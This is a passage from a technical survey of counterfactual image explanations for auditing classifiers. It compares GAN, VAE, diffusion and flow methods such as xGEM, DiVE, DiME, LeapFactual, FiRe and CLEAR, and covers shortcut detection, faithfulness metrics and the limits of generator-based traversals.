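The workers chose "smile and gender" for only 12.5% of the biased classifier's 200 series, and for none of the other classifier's 200, which is a real difference between the classifiers. Counting every other answer for the biased classifier as wrong would put overall accuracy at 56.25%, barely better than guessing, but would be too harsh because many of the series may not have changed gender visibly. Singla and colleagues point out that the workers' rate is close to the oracle's 12% for the "smiling" target. Still, someone who looked at only one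 of the biased classifier's series would most likely have missed the bias.

The workers agreed only slightly more than chance would produce, with a kappa of 0.09 for the biased classifier, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Singla and colleagues attribute this to the changes being subtle and spread over large parts of the face. The bias was much easier to see when they placed the biased and unbiased classifiers' images of the same person side by side, but they acknowledge that an unbiased classifier would not be available in practice.

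Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, argue that asking people to recognise a changing smile is too easy and a poor test of whether they understand the classifier. They asked participants which attributes a classifier used, and could check the answers because they had built the images. The images show two kinds of abstract animal that differ in the position of their legs. The animals' colour helps to tell them apart when the legs are ambiguous. Their shape is correlated with the class but adds no information in those cases, and the background is irrelevant.

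To find out which attributes the trained classifier used, Sixt and colleagues changed one at a time. Changing leg position flipped 41.7% of predictions, colour 7.1%, shape 3.9% and background 2.6%. The rates for shape and background are close, but changes in shape moved the logit in a fairly consistent direction, while changes in background moved it almost at random. A count of flips alone would have made background, which is irrelevant, look nearly as important as shape, which is biased. The same caution applies to the confounding metric, which counts gender changes in either direction, and is another reason to prefer the breakdown by group.

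In the main study, with 240 participants, counterfactual series did about as well overall as a grid of 50 images sorted by the classifier's logit, though the series helped people identify some attributes more accurately. The counterfactuals came from an invertible network, so they had no reconstruction error, and GAN or VAE traversals might do worse. A sorted grid is probably the better place to start when auditing a classifier, since it requires no generator.

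### Biases with several causes

A classifier can learn more than one shortcut, and a single path may reveal only one. Ghandeharioun and colleagues planted two shortcuts in a smile classifier to test DISSECT. In the classifier's training data, every smiling person had blond hair or bangs, and everyone else had dark hair without bangs. One of DISSECT's two concepts mainly turned hair blond, while the other moved the image towards having bangs without changing the hair colour. Without the network that separates the concepts, both made the same change.

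This evidence comes from example images. The accompanying measurements show that a separate network could distinguish the two concepts, but they do not include how often hair colour or bangs changed. The test also did not include a smile classifier trained without the shortcuts, so it is unclear how much of the blond hair would have appeared anyway.

Their artificial scenes with red objects or cyan floors give a more exact answer because the rule is known completely. When a scene has both, changing one colour is not enough to get it rejected, and both of DISSECT's concepts correctly changed the two colours together. In the other direction, changing one colour was enough. A user who saw only rejected scenes could mistake the rule for one that requires both colours, so it helps to run traversals both ways.

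Rodríguez and colleagues tested DiVE on printed letters, giving each letter its own set of fonts so that the classifier could use the font as a shortcut. A counterfactual succeeded if it changed the classifier's predicted letter but not an oracle's. DiVE did better than xGEM, even when its VAE was trained on a different set of letters, which makes it less likely that the VAE had just learned the planted link between letters and fonts. But an adversarial change would also count as a success, as it would in DiVE's tests on faces.

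### Comparing classifiers through one generator

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) states the usual inference cautiously: if a counterfactual changes a feature that does not cause the class, the classifier might have learned a shortcut. The xGEM experiment shows why this caution is needed. Nearly half of the black-haired men changed perceived gender under the ordinary classifier, but that figure alone is not enough to distinguish the classifier's effect from the generator's.

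A second classifier helps because xGEM can run on both with the same VAE, photographs, oracle and search settings. If the VAE tends to make blond people look female, this affects the results for both classifiers. The rise from 4.8% to 50.2% for blond women is therefore strong evidence that the classifiers differ, even though neither figure measures bias on an absolute scale. DiVE's comparison has the same advantage.

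Progressive Exaggeration's comparison is weaker because each classifier has its own generator, and Rodríguez and colleagues note that this generator is trained on the same data as the classifier. The biased smile classifier was trained on photographs in which only men smiled, so its generator could have made smiling faces look male even if the classifier did not use gender.

Even when two classifiers share a generator, one classifier's boundary can lie farther away. If so, its traversals are longer and more likely to change gender by accident. Comparing d₀ from the two classifiers' confidence curves would show whether their paths have similar lengths, and counting gender changes at equal distances would be fairer than counting them only at the crossing. None of these experiments reports such a comparison.

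An auditor rarely has an unbiased version of the classifier for comparison, but may be able to train a reference classifier on balanced data, as Singla and colleagues did. Balancing the data requires labels for the suspected attribute, so this method is better suited to testing for a suspected bias than to discovering an unsuspected one. Comparing successive versions of a classifier using the same generator doesn't require these labels for the search itself, and can at least show that the new version responds to something the old one did not.

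## What a traversal cannot show about a classifier

Comparing two classifiers with the same generator can show that they differ, but not which features either one uses. A traversal samples the decision boundary only at images the generator can produce, and its path there depends partly on the generator. As a result, a feature the classifier ignores may change in the images, while a feature that strongly affects the classifier may stay the same.

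### A linear example

Both problems occur even when the generator and the classifier are linear. Suppose an image consists of three numbers, which represent the smile, gender presentation and fine skin texture. The classifier's score is wᵀx with w = (1, 0, 2), so it uses the smile, ignores gender presentation and responds most strongly to texture. The generator is x = Az, where the code z has two numbers and the rows of A are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 0). Raising the first code number by 1 adds 1 to the smile and 0.8 to gender presentation. The second changes only gender presentation, and neither affects texture.

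As a function of the code, the score is wᵀAz, and its gradient is Aᵀw. The plain search, which Goldwasser and Hooker use without a distance term, takes the step

z ← z + η · Aᵀw

Multiplying this change in the code by A gives the change in the image:

η · AAᵀw

Here Aᵀw is (1, 0), so the image moves along (1, 0.8, 0). The table compares this with a search over the image itself, with the step corrected for the pull-back metric, and with a second classifier.

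| | Smile | Gender presentation | Fine texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's weights | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Step in image space | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Plain latent step | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Corrected latent step | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain latent step for a classifier that uses only gender presentation | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

If the codes come from a standard Gaussian distribution, AAᵀ is the covariance matrix of the generated images, and each feature moves in proportion to its covariance with the classifier's score. A plain traversal therefore shows which features tend to occur with a high score in the generator's images, whether or not the classifier uses them. Gender presentation moves here only because it correlates with smiling at 0.8 in those images. A similar correlation could explain some of the changes in perceived gender seen in 45.5% of black-haired men under the ordinary hair-colour classifier.

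In the last row of the table, a classifier that uses only the smile and one that uses only gender presentation produce nearly the same pictures, and few people could tell them apart by eye.

The corrected step leaves gender presentation unchanged because this generator can change the smile separately when both numbers in the code change together. If the code had only its first number, every step would change both features, and no correction could prevent that.

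Neither kind of latent step reveals that the classifier uses the texture. Raising the texture's weight from 2 to 200 would not change any picture or score in the traversal. If the classifier used only texture, the search would never move, and the failure would be as obvious as it was for the ordinary generator that produced only healthy retinal scans. But when the classifier also uses the smile, the search succeeds, and you can't tell from the result that the texture is missing.

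Goldwasser and Hooker train a model for each labelled attribute and score the attribute by how much that model's output changes between the original image and the counterfactual. They combine the scores over many images to find which features drive the predictions. In the linear example, the weights are 1, 0 and 2, but the scores would be in the proportion 1 to 0.8 to 0. The scores are useful for searching a large set of counterfactuals because they describe what changed in each image, but they do not measure what the classifier used.

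### Nonlinear generators and classifiers

In a real generator, the Jacobian J(z) replaces A, and the classifier's gradient with respect to the pixels replaces w. *Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) proves a general version of the linear result for smooth, invertible generators. A gradient step in the latent space is a gradient step along the data manifold, with distances measured in the latent space, up to an error that shrinks with the square of the step size.

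Several parts of the linear example then hold only approximately. The Jacobian changes along the path, so a feature that is out of reach at one code may become reachable a few steps later. Only features that the generator cannot produce from any code stay permanently out of reach. The correlations can also vary, for instance if smiling goes with makeup in young faces but not in old ones. If the classifier is nonlinear, a missing texture can still affect the search by changing how strongly the classifier responds to the smile.

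The path can also depend on how the codes are arranged. Two linear generators that use standard Gaussian codes and produce the same distribution of images have the same AAᵀ, so they give the same path. Nonlinear generators can produce the same distribution from differently arranged codes and give different paths. The metric that Pegios and colleagues use removes this dependence, but the search still cannot find images outside the generator's range.

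### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) argue that a separate generator can make a poor classifier look sensible. They trained a simple network on MNIST without protection against adversarial examples, then turned a 9 into a 7 in three ways. A pixel search barely changed the digit, and a second method without a generator produced something like an adversarial example. REVISE, which uses a VAE, produced a much more convincing 7. The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7, so its predictions are no reason to treat the convincing one as the true explanation.

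A counterfactual is plausible if it looks like a sample from the real images of the target class, and faithful if it looks like a sample from what the classifier has learned about that class. What the classifier has learned is estimated by starting from random images and repeatedly changing them to raise the target class's logit, with some noise added at each step. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from the resulting images, and its implausibility is its average distance from real training images of the target class.

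Their own method, ECCCo, normally searches without a generator. It adds penalties that favour a high target logit and low uncertainty, so the results should look realistic only if the classifier has learned realistic features. These are the results on MNIST, where lower is better throughout:

| | Unfaithfulness, simple network | Implausibility, simple network | Unfaithfulness, convolutional network | Implausibility, convolutional network |
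|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | 0.247 | 0.344 | 0.249 | 0.335 |
| REVISE | 0.248 | 0.301 | 0.248 | 0.301 |
| ECCCo | 0.243 | 0.420 | 0.248 | 0.387 |

This evidence is weaker than the argument it supports. ECCCo's advantage in faithfulness is about 2% for the simple network and disappears for the convolutional one, and its images are much less plausible. On housing data, ECCCo was more faithful than REVISE for an ordinary set of networks (3.69 against 3.96, where lower is better), but the two were almost equally faithful (1.40 and 1.39) for networks that had also learned to generate data. A generator therefore does little harm to faithfulness when the classifier has learned realistic features, but an auditor cannot assume in advance that it has.

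The measure also depends on more than the classifier's predictions. Adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount varies from image to image. But it changes which images have a high target logit, so two classifiers with identical predictions could receive different faithfulness scores.

Other researchers try to make counterfactuals both faithful and plausible. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) does this by changing how the classifier is trained, which helps someone building a new classifier but not someone auditing an existing one. Chowdhury and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and compute the path in its own feature space, where its last layer gives an exact, flat boundary. They still need a trained generator to turn the features into images. When they trained the generator with an ordinary penalty on pixel distance, it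 learned to add invisible noise that changed the prediction, so they had to replace the penalty.

### Counterfactuals without a generator

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to using one black box to explain another. When a GAN adds a tumour to a brain scan, the result could reflect the classifier's boundary, the typical tumour the GAN has learned to generate, or an artefact of the search. They also argue that a counterfactual for an audit need not be realistic, because the auditor should know if a small change that looks nothing like a tumour makes the classifier report one.

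Their method starts from a scan that the classifier labels healthy:

1. Find the most similar scan that the classifier labels as showing a tumour.
2. Find a small set of pixels in that scan that is enough for the "tumour" label when a constant value covers everything else.
3. Choose a small rectangle in the healthy scan and move its pixel values step by step towards the values found in step 2.
4. Stop when the label changes. If it does not, try a larger rectangle.

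Kelly and colleagues tested this method on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions. They report that it changed the classifier's predictions while keeping the images closer to the originals than generative methods did. The source of every change is also known, which is not the case with any GAN.

Even without the generator, the result depends on the reference scans, the distance used to choose between them and the shape of the rectangle, as well as on the classifier. Step 3 transfers pixel values but not their arrangement, so it could show that brighter pixels in one place are enough to change the label, but not whether the classifier responds to a tumour's shape.

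The argument for using generators is that their edits reveal more useful things about a classifier than blind pixel edits do. Goldwasser and Hooker argue that editing pixels blindly is unlikely to produce a recognisably meaningful change, even setting aside adversarial examples. Lenkiewicz and colleagues require a visual counterfactual to make a meaningful change, such as adding a smile, while preserving the background, pose and identity. Someone deciding whether to use a smile classifier on holiday photographs mostly wants to know how it responds to differences that occur in such photographs.

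In the linear example, the weight of 2 on texture hardly matters if texture barely varies in real photographs. If its standard deviation is 0.01, texture would typically move the score by 0.02, compared with 1 for the smile. Leaving texture out of the traversal is then harmless, and even helpful. But if texture varies as much as smiles do in real photographs, and only the generator smooths it away, the traversal leaves out the feature that affects the predictions most. Comparing how much a feature varies in real and generated images can show which case applies, but only for features someone has thought to measure. A pixel search can help with the others, since it isn't restricted to images the generator can produce.

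### Realistic changes that fool the classifier

Even a realistic counterfactual does not always reveal a fault in the classifier. If a search turns a 4 into a clear 9 and the prediction changes to 9, the classifier is right about both images. If the prediction changes to 9 while the digit is still clearly a 4, the classifier has made an on-manifold error, meaning that a realistic change flipped the prediction but not the true class.

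In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) define such errors by comparing the classifier's prediction with the true probability of each class given the image. Those probabilities are unknown for real images, so they train a separate encoder and generator for each class. A generator trained only on 5s should produce only 5s. They then search its latent space for a code whose image the classifier labels as something else, changing each number in the code by at most 0.3.

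The errors included an 8 without its tail and a pullover without its collar. They were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, which left the data manifold almost at a right angle. On a set of artificial letters whose manifold is known exactly, the point on the manifold nearest to such an example was almost always the original image.

A generator for a single class is only a partial safeguard. Stutz and colleagues' trained generators produced some malformed letters, and on CelebA generator quality clearly limited the results. A single-class generator also excludes the changes of true class that an ordinary counterfactual search is meant to find.

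The alternative is to ask people. In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) generated images with BigGAN and changed the values inside its layers until an ImageNet classifier gave a randomly chosen wrong label. In one case, the classifier labelled a volcano as a goldfish after the changes darkened the sky and added some lava and a rocky outcrop. Five people voted on whether each changed image still showed its original class. They also voted on the original images, and rejected about 53 of every 192 because BigGAN had not produced a recognisable example of the intended class. This check kept many generator errors from being counted as classifier errors.

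For each of four classifiers, Dunn and colleagues found changes that produced the wrong label for more than 80% of the images. They also measured the average size of the changes needed in different parts of the generator. Early layers control coarse features such as shape, and late layers control fine features such as texture. A higher average means a more robust classifier, but only numbers in the same column are comparable.

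| | First six layers | Last six layers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet | 97 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained, first version | 33 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained, second version | 29 | 102 |

The adversarially trained classifiers are more robust than the ordinary ones to fine changes but less robust to coarse changes. An auditor who searched only the generator's early layers would rank the classifiers in nearly the opposite order from one who searched only its late layers. Most traversals change the code that enters the generator, so they may largely miss the fine features that an ordinary ResNet-50 is especially sensitive to. Dunn and colleagues warn against relying on their method alone, because GANs do not learn every kind of variation in their training data.

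For a smile classifier, the same check is to ask people who have not seen its output whether the person is smiling in the original and in the counterfactual. If the prediction has flipped but they agree that the smile is unchanged, the classifier has made an error. An "unclear" option is also useful because an image near the decision boundary may show half a smile and have no definite true class.

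### Separating the generator from the classifier

Repeating the search with another generator can reveal that a correlation came from the first generator rather than the classifier. In the linear example, a generator in which smiles and gender presentation vary independently would change only the smile. The second generator needs different training data, though, because generators trained on the same photographs will probably share correlations and gaps.

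A more powerful generator does not necessarily make an explanation more trustworthy. *GRAIL* (2026), which explains time-series predictions using a Gaussian process, a conditional VAE or a diffusion model as its generator, warns that a more powerful generator can raise the measured faithfulness. It also reports that the generator's uncertainty estimates were badly wrong on the same kinds of data where the explanations scored best. The generator therefore needs its own tests, such as comparing object frequencies, as Bau and colleagues did for GANs.

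Another check is to replace the classifier's trained weights with random ones and repeat the search. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which is about language models, repeats the conclusion of Adebayo and colleagues (2018) that a method explains nothing about the model if its output survives this replacement. For a traversal, it is useful to look at which changes in the image survive. If faces still become more feminine as a random classifier's score rises, the generator probably tends to produce that change.

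The linear generator shows why a few random classifiers are not enough. It magnifies changes in which smile and gender presentation rise together nine times as much as changes in which one rises and the other falls. Most random classifiers will therefore move both in the same direction, some upwards and some downwards. Running many of them shows how often the two change together when the weights are random. A traversal that depends on the classifier's weights passes only a minimum test, since it could still depend on them in a misleading way.

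One can also test a counterfactual by making many small changes to its latent code and counting how often the prediction stays the same. This approximately checks a requirement set by Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, that realistic images close to a faithful counterfactual receive the same new class. A counterfactual exactly on the decision boundary will fail because about half of its neighbours lie on the other side, so the test should use an image slightly past the boundary.

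Bender and colleagues also require the change to point in the direction that most affects the classifier. This requirement alone would favour adversarial examples, so they require the counterfactual to be a realistic image as well. In the linear example, the step in image space meets the direction requirement exactly, while the plain latent step is about 70 degrees off.

The most direct check is to change only the suspected feature. In the linear example, raising gender presentation, smile and texture by 1 each, one at a time, changes the score by 0, 1 and 2 respectively, which recovers the weights exactly. Such isolated changes are harder to make in photographs. One way is to paste an object into a real picture, which works even for objects that the generator cannot draw.

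Bender and colleagues automate a version of this check. Their method, DiDAE, represents an image using a large set of directions in the feature space of a pretrained model. It moves the image along one direction, decodes the result with a diffusion model and runs the real classifier on it. An edit counts as a "verified flip" only if the classifier's prediction changes and re-encoding the new image confirms that the intended feature changed.

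One test used a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats that had been trained to rely on water jets. A fast approximation of the classifier predicted that moving along the water-jet direction would flip 444 images. The real classifier's prediction flipped for 109, and 92 of those were verified. For a direction automatically labeled "hertfordshire", the approximation predicted 309 flips, but only 4 were verified. If the images had not been decoded, this irrelevant direction would have ranked second.

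Verification confirms that the intended feature changed, but not that everything else stayed the same, so someone still has to look at the images to find out what a direction means. In another classifier, a direction labelled "tracks" produced a view straight down a railway line, often with no railway car in the picture.

### Scores for fidelity

Bender and colleagues combine several measures of how well counterfactuals reflect the classifier:

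- The non-adversarial rate is the share of successful counterfactuals that also change the prediction of a second classifier, which has learned to imitate the first from a separate starting point.
- The non-adversarial flip rate is the share of all original images for which the method changes both predictions.
- Unbiasedness tests whether the edits favour the feature that the classifier relies on most. Suppose the classifier follows hair colour in 80% of cases where hair colour and gender point to different classes. If hair colour changes more than gender in only 40% of the edits, the ratio is 0.5 and so is the score. A ratio of 2 would also score 0.5.
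- Gain measures whether the counterfactuals help to repair the classifier. A teacher, either a person or a better classifier, gives them correct labels, and the classifier trains on them. Gain is the share of the gap to perfect accuracy that this closes, averaged over groups such as blond men and blond women.

The table shows three diffusion-based methods on a CelebA hair-colour classifier with a link to gender. DAE moves every image along one direction, SCE searches with the classifier's gradient, and DiDAE changes one feature at a time.

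| | DAE | SCE | DiDAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-adversarial rate | 95.4% | 96.5% | 82.7% |
| Non-adversarial flip rate | 53.6% | 96.5% | 58.9% |
| Unbiasedness | 24.0% | 77.9% | 72.3% |
| Gain | 5.0% | 23.4% | 35.5% |

DAE shows why one measure is not enough, since nearly all its successful edits fool the second classifier but do little to repair the first. SCE leads on the first three rows, but many of its edits add masks and textures that do not look like parts of a face. Bender and colleagues give Gain the most weight because a pattern that fooled every classifier trained on the same data would pass all the measures except Gain, since the classifier would learn nothing useful from it. The SCE figures come from one run and the others from four. The model that scores unbiasedness was trained on the same labels as DiDAE's directions, which favours DiDAE.

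A correct explanation can also lower the non-adversarial rate. If the target classifier relies on an unusual texture that its imitator never learned, a counterfactual with that texture will change only the target's prediction and count as adversarial, even though an auditor may be looking for exactly this kind of quirk. Gain may be high even if most of the counterfactuals are misleading, because a few good examples may be enough to repair a simple classifier.

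### Equally accurate classifiers

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can have different decision boundaries, because accuracy measures only how often predictions are right. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects counterfactuals. Each classifier has a frozen pretrained encoder and a trained linear final layer. They search directly in the encoder's feature space, raising the logit of the second most likely class until the prediction changes or the search reaches its step limit. If a step goes beyond a fixed distance from the starting point, the search moves back to that distance and continues. The flip rate is the share of images whose prediction changes. The search uses no generator, so differences between classifiers cannot come from one.

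The table compares classifiers with different encoders, ResNet-50 and ViT. It also compares final layers retrained several times on the same encoder, changing only the random starting point. Differences are in percentage points. For the two encoders they are averages over five runs, and for the retrained final layers they are the largest differences between any two layers.

| | Shapes | MNIST | Chest X-rays |
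|---|---|---|---|
| Different encoders, accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Different encoders, flip rate | 53 | 65 | 27 |
| ResNet-50 with retrained final layers, accuracy | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| ResNet-50 with retrained final layers, flip rate | 13 | 12 | 22 |
| ViT with retrained final layers, accuracy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ViT with retrained final layers, flip rate | 11 | 22 | 6 |

The 65-point gap on MNIST is weaker evidence than the smaller differences of 6 to 22 points among the retrained final layers. All classifiers on a dataset have the same distance limit, but a distance of 1 can be a large change in one encoder's feature space and a small change in another's, so some of the 65-point gap may come from this difference in scale. The retrained final layers avoid this problem because they share one feature space.

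The fixed number of steps could affect how the classifiers rank. Doubling a final layer's logits leaves the predicted classes unchanged but doubles the length of each plain gradient step, so the search may reach the decision boundary within the step limit when it otherwise would not. Gemou and colleagues found that, of the settings they varied, the choice of optimizer had the smallest effect on the ranking. One of the optimizers, Adam, largely ignores the overall size of the gradient, so step length is unlikely to explain the whole ranking.

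Some searches crossed the classifier's decision boundary but stopped far from any real example of the new class. An image's distance from the boundary predicted the flip rate much better than accuracy did, and adding the image's distance from examples of the target class improved the prediction further. Stronger regularization of the final layer moved the boundary farther from the images and lowered the flip rate, but hardly changed accuracy.

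Because the search takes place in feature space, some points it reaches may not correspond to any possible image. The experiments also cover only linear final layers on fixed encoders, so the size of the effect may differ in networks trained end to end. Still, retraining only the last layer can change which predictions are easy to flip. An audit of one version of a classifier is therefore weak evidence about the next, even if both are equally accurate.

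## How GAN and VAE traversals compare with diffusion and flow methods

Since 2022, researchers have increasingly made counterfactual images with diffusion and flow models instead of GANs and VAEs. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To change a prediction, one mixes the photograph with random noise, then removes the noise in small steps while the target classifier's gradient pushes each step towards the new class. A flow model instead predicts a velocity, the direction in which the noisy image should move to become realistic. As in xGEM, the classifier supplies a gradient and a penalty discourages changes to the photograph, but the noisy image replaces the latent code. The noisy image usually has as many values as the photograph, so it can keep details that a short code has to discard.

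### How DiME guides a diffusion model

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced an early method of this kind, DiME. It adds only enough noise for the last 60 of 200 denoising steps, so the coarse structure of the face remains. At each step, it draws the next noisy image from a Gaussian with mean

μ(z) − Σ(z) · ∇z L

where z is the current noisy image, μ and Σ are the mean and covariance that the diffusion model predicts, and L combines the classifier loss with a perceptual distance from the photograph. If the prediction has not changed by the end, DiME starts again with more weight on the classifier loss.

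The target classifier has learned only from clean images, so DiME finishes the denoising at every step to give it one. That takes 60 + 59 + … + 1 runs of the network, or about 1,800 per counterfactual. When Jeanneret and colleagues gave the classifier the noisy image directly, only 19.7% of predictions changed, compared with 97.9% for the full method. FastDiME, from *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), needs less computation because it estimates the clean image in a single step. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *FiRe* that FastDiME changed 99.0% of smile predictions on CelebA, with a slightly worse FID than DiME (4.18 against 3.17).

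A VAE search passes the classifier's gradient back through the decoder. Doing the same through dozens of denoising steps would take too much memory, so DiME computes the gradient for the clean image and divides it by a constant that depends on the noise level. This skips the filtering that a decoder's Jacobian provides, so the later denoising steps have to remove any adversarial noise.

### Smile and age on CelebA

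Jeanneret and colleagues compared DiME with DiVE, the VAE method that searches for several counterfactuals at once. DiVE as published changed only 44.6% of smile predictions, so they ran it again with 100 optimization steps. The table gives their results for both methods on 128-by-128 CelebA faces.

| | DiVE, 100 steps, smile | DiME, smile | DiVE, 100 steps, young | DiME, young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
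| Prediction changed | 92.0% | 97.6% | 93.4% | 98.9% |
| FID (lower is better) | 36.8 | 3.17 | 39.9 | 4.15 |
| Face verification | 73.4% | 98.3% | 52.2% | 95.3% |
| Attributes changed | 4.63 | 3.72 | 4.27 | 3.13 |

DiME is better on every row, by a wide margin on image quality and identity. The published version of DiVE had a face-verification accuracy of 97.3% for smiles, but that figure covers only successful counterfactuals, which probably came from the faces that were easiest to change.

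The gap in FID reflects reconstruction quality as much as the edits. DiVE compresses each face into 128 numbers, which loses much of the hair and background before the search begins. A better generator closes most of the gap. In the usual benchmark figures for smiles on 256-by-256 CelebA-HQ faces, DiVE has an FID of 107.0 and a face-verification accuracy of 35.7%. STEEX, a 2022 method that edits regions of the face with a GAN, has 21.9 and 97.6%, and DiME has 18.1 and 96.7%. DiME's clearest advantage over STEEX is that it changes fewer attributes, 2.63 against 5.27.

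The CelebA-HQ comparison is less controlled than it appears in the table because later papers copy older results. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* takes its CelebA figures for DiVE, STEEX and DiME from *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), which took its own figures from the DiME and STEEX papers. Copying has also introduced mistakes. Jeanneret and colleagues list 4.58 changed attributes for DiVE on the age classifier, but in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* that is the figure for DiVE-FisherSpectral, and plain DiVE has 4.81.

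The evidence on Progressive Exaggeration is indirect for the same reason. Its FID of 35.8 for smiles is far worse than DiME's 3.17, but the 35.8 comes from Singla and colleagues' original experiment. Jeanneret and colleagues did not rerun the method or test StylEx.

Changing fewer attributes is not always better. If a smile classifier also relies on lipstick, a faithful counterfactual may need to change both. Jeanneret and colleagues propose the Correlation Difference, which compares each attribute's correlation with smiling in the CelebA labels to the correlation between the two attributes' changes in the counterfactuals, and sums the absolute differences across attributes. DiME and DiVE scored almost the same, at 2.30 and 2.36. But this measure compares the counterfactuals with the dataset rather than the classifier. If a classifier ignores lipstick, counterfactuals that correctly leave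 it unchanged can get a worse score.

DiME also produces more varied counterfactuals. The average LPIPS distance between five runs on the same face was 0.213 for DiME, compared with 0.044 for DiVE and 0.086 for DiVE-FisherSpectral, even though DiVE has a loss that rewards diversity. Some of DiME's variety may come from the random noise, and the comparison includes images that failed to change the prediction.

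### Diffusion in a latent space

In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Schrodi, Farid and colleagues run the denoising on the latent code of a pretrained autoencoder. One version uses Stable Diffusion with a text prompt, so it needs no training for a new classifier or for most new datasets of ordinary photographs.

Schrodi and colleagues filter the classifier's gradient because plain guidance gave blurry, unrealistic images. They use the difference between the diffusion model's predictions with and without the prompt as an estimate of how to make an image look more like the target class. The filter sets the classifier's gradient to zero wherever its direction differs too much from that estimate. On ImageNet this improved the FID of the text version from 38.0 to 21.0, but the share of changed predictions fell from 98.5% to 84.4%. Schrodi and colleagues acknowledge that the filter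 can suppress the classifier's signal. The filter is especially likely to remove a quirk that only the target classifier has, since the diffusion model's estimate would not point the same way.

The method can still find real faults in a classifier. For bald eagles that a ResNet-50 had labelled as kites, the counterfactuals added white heads and tails, which young bald eagles lack. Schrodi and colleagues then collected photographs of young bald eagles from the internet, and the classifier misclassified 88% of them.

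### LeapFactual and the true boundary

Cao and colleagues object to stopping as soon as the predicted label changes. The classifier's learned boundary may differ from the true one, so a digit that has just become a "6" to the classifier may lack the features of a real 6. Their method, LeapFactual, keeps the VAE or GAN and adds a flow between its latent codes and Gaussian noise:

1. For training, take the code z₁ of an image, the class c that the classifier predicts for it, and a random Gaussian vector z₀. Train a network to predict z₁ − z₀ from c and a point on the line between the two vectors.
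2. To explain an image, run the flow backwards from its code with the current class as the condition. This removes information about the class and keeps the rest, such as handwriting style.
3. Run the flow forwards with the target class as the condition.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with small step sizes until the prediction changes.
5. For what Cao and colleagues call a reliable counterfactual, continue with forward steps that are slightly longer than the backward ones.

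LeapFactual needs only the classifier's labels, so a person could take the classifier's place. On Morpho-MNIST, it reached the target digit in 99% of cases, compared with 94% for a conditional generator and 83% for the gradient search. It also preserved the digits' area, slant and stroke thickness better than either. LeapFactual used the same VAE as the gradient search, so its improvement over that search comes from how it moves through the latent space.

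To test step 5, Cao and colleagues trained a galaxy classifier on 20% of the available images, then added counterfactuals labelled with their target classes to the training data. Ordinary counterfactuals lowered the classifier's accuracy from 81.1% to 79.7%, so many of them evidently did not match their labels. Reliable counterfactuals raised it to 82.4%, and training on all the real images gave 85.3%.

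This makes reliable counterfactuals better training data, but not necessarily better explanations. An image between the learned and true boundaries shows a classifier error, but step 5 moves past it to an image that the classifier probably gets right. An auditor should look at the first image that changes the prediction as well as the final one.

### FiRe and CLEAR

With FiRe, Zeng and colleagues return to an approach close to xGEM's. FiRe keeps the image at one noise level, rather than moving from high noise to low, and changes it with up to 15 gradient updates. A network predicts the clean image in a single pass, much as a decoder would, and the gradient flows back through that network. The search stops when the target probability reaches 0.85. One mask limits where changes can build up in the noisy image, and another limits which of them appear in the final image.

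Most of the improvement comes from the masks. For smiles on CelebA-HQ, a version with changing noise levels had an FID of 31.49, and fixing the noise level reduced it to 19.13. Adding the masks reduced it to 3.97, and adding the adaptive step size and early stopping reduced it to 1.98.

*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a flow model to generate codes in the latent space of a frozen VAE. When the classifier's push opposes the flow's velocity, CLEAR weakens only the opposing part of the push and keeps the part perpendicular to the velocity. It removes 20% of the opposing part when the cosine between push and velocity is −0.1, and all of it when the cosine is −0.5 or below. Removing all of the opposing part every time reduced the share of changed predictions from 99.6% to 95.6%, while never weakening it raised the FID from 2.18 to 4.47.

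CLEAR also deals with part of the inversion problem by copying every pixel outside the editable region from the original photograph, so the VAE cannot leave out a detail such as an earring there. The reconstruction can still be wrong inside the region.

CLEAR has a much better FID than DiME for smiles on CelebA-HQ (2.18 against 18.1). The gap is smaller on sFID (17.4 against 27.7), a variant meant to give less credit for leaving most of the image unchanged. FiRe, CLEAR and their main competitor, *MaskDiME* (2026), all score 100% on face verification, so this measure no longer distinguishes the newest methods.

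The masks also limit what these methods can reveal. CLEAR starts from the top 5% of pixels in a saliency map for smile, or the top 12% for age, and widens that region slightly. The low number of changed attributes therefore partly results from these settings. If an age classifier responds to skin texture across the whole face, a mask this small could hide most of the effect.

### The cost of each approach

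These methods differ most in what someone has to train before making the first explanation.

| | For a new dataset | For another classifier on the same data | For each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | Conditional GAN | A new conditional GAN | One pass |
| DiVE | VAE | Nothing | 100 gradient steps in the comparison with DiME |
| DiME | Diffusion model | Nothing | About 1,800 network runs |
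| LeapFactual | VAE or GAN, and a flow | A new flow | Repeated short runs of the flow |
| FiRe | Clean-image predictor | Nothing | Up to 15 updates |
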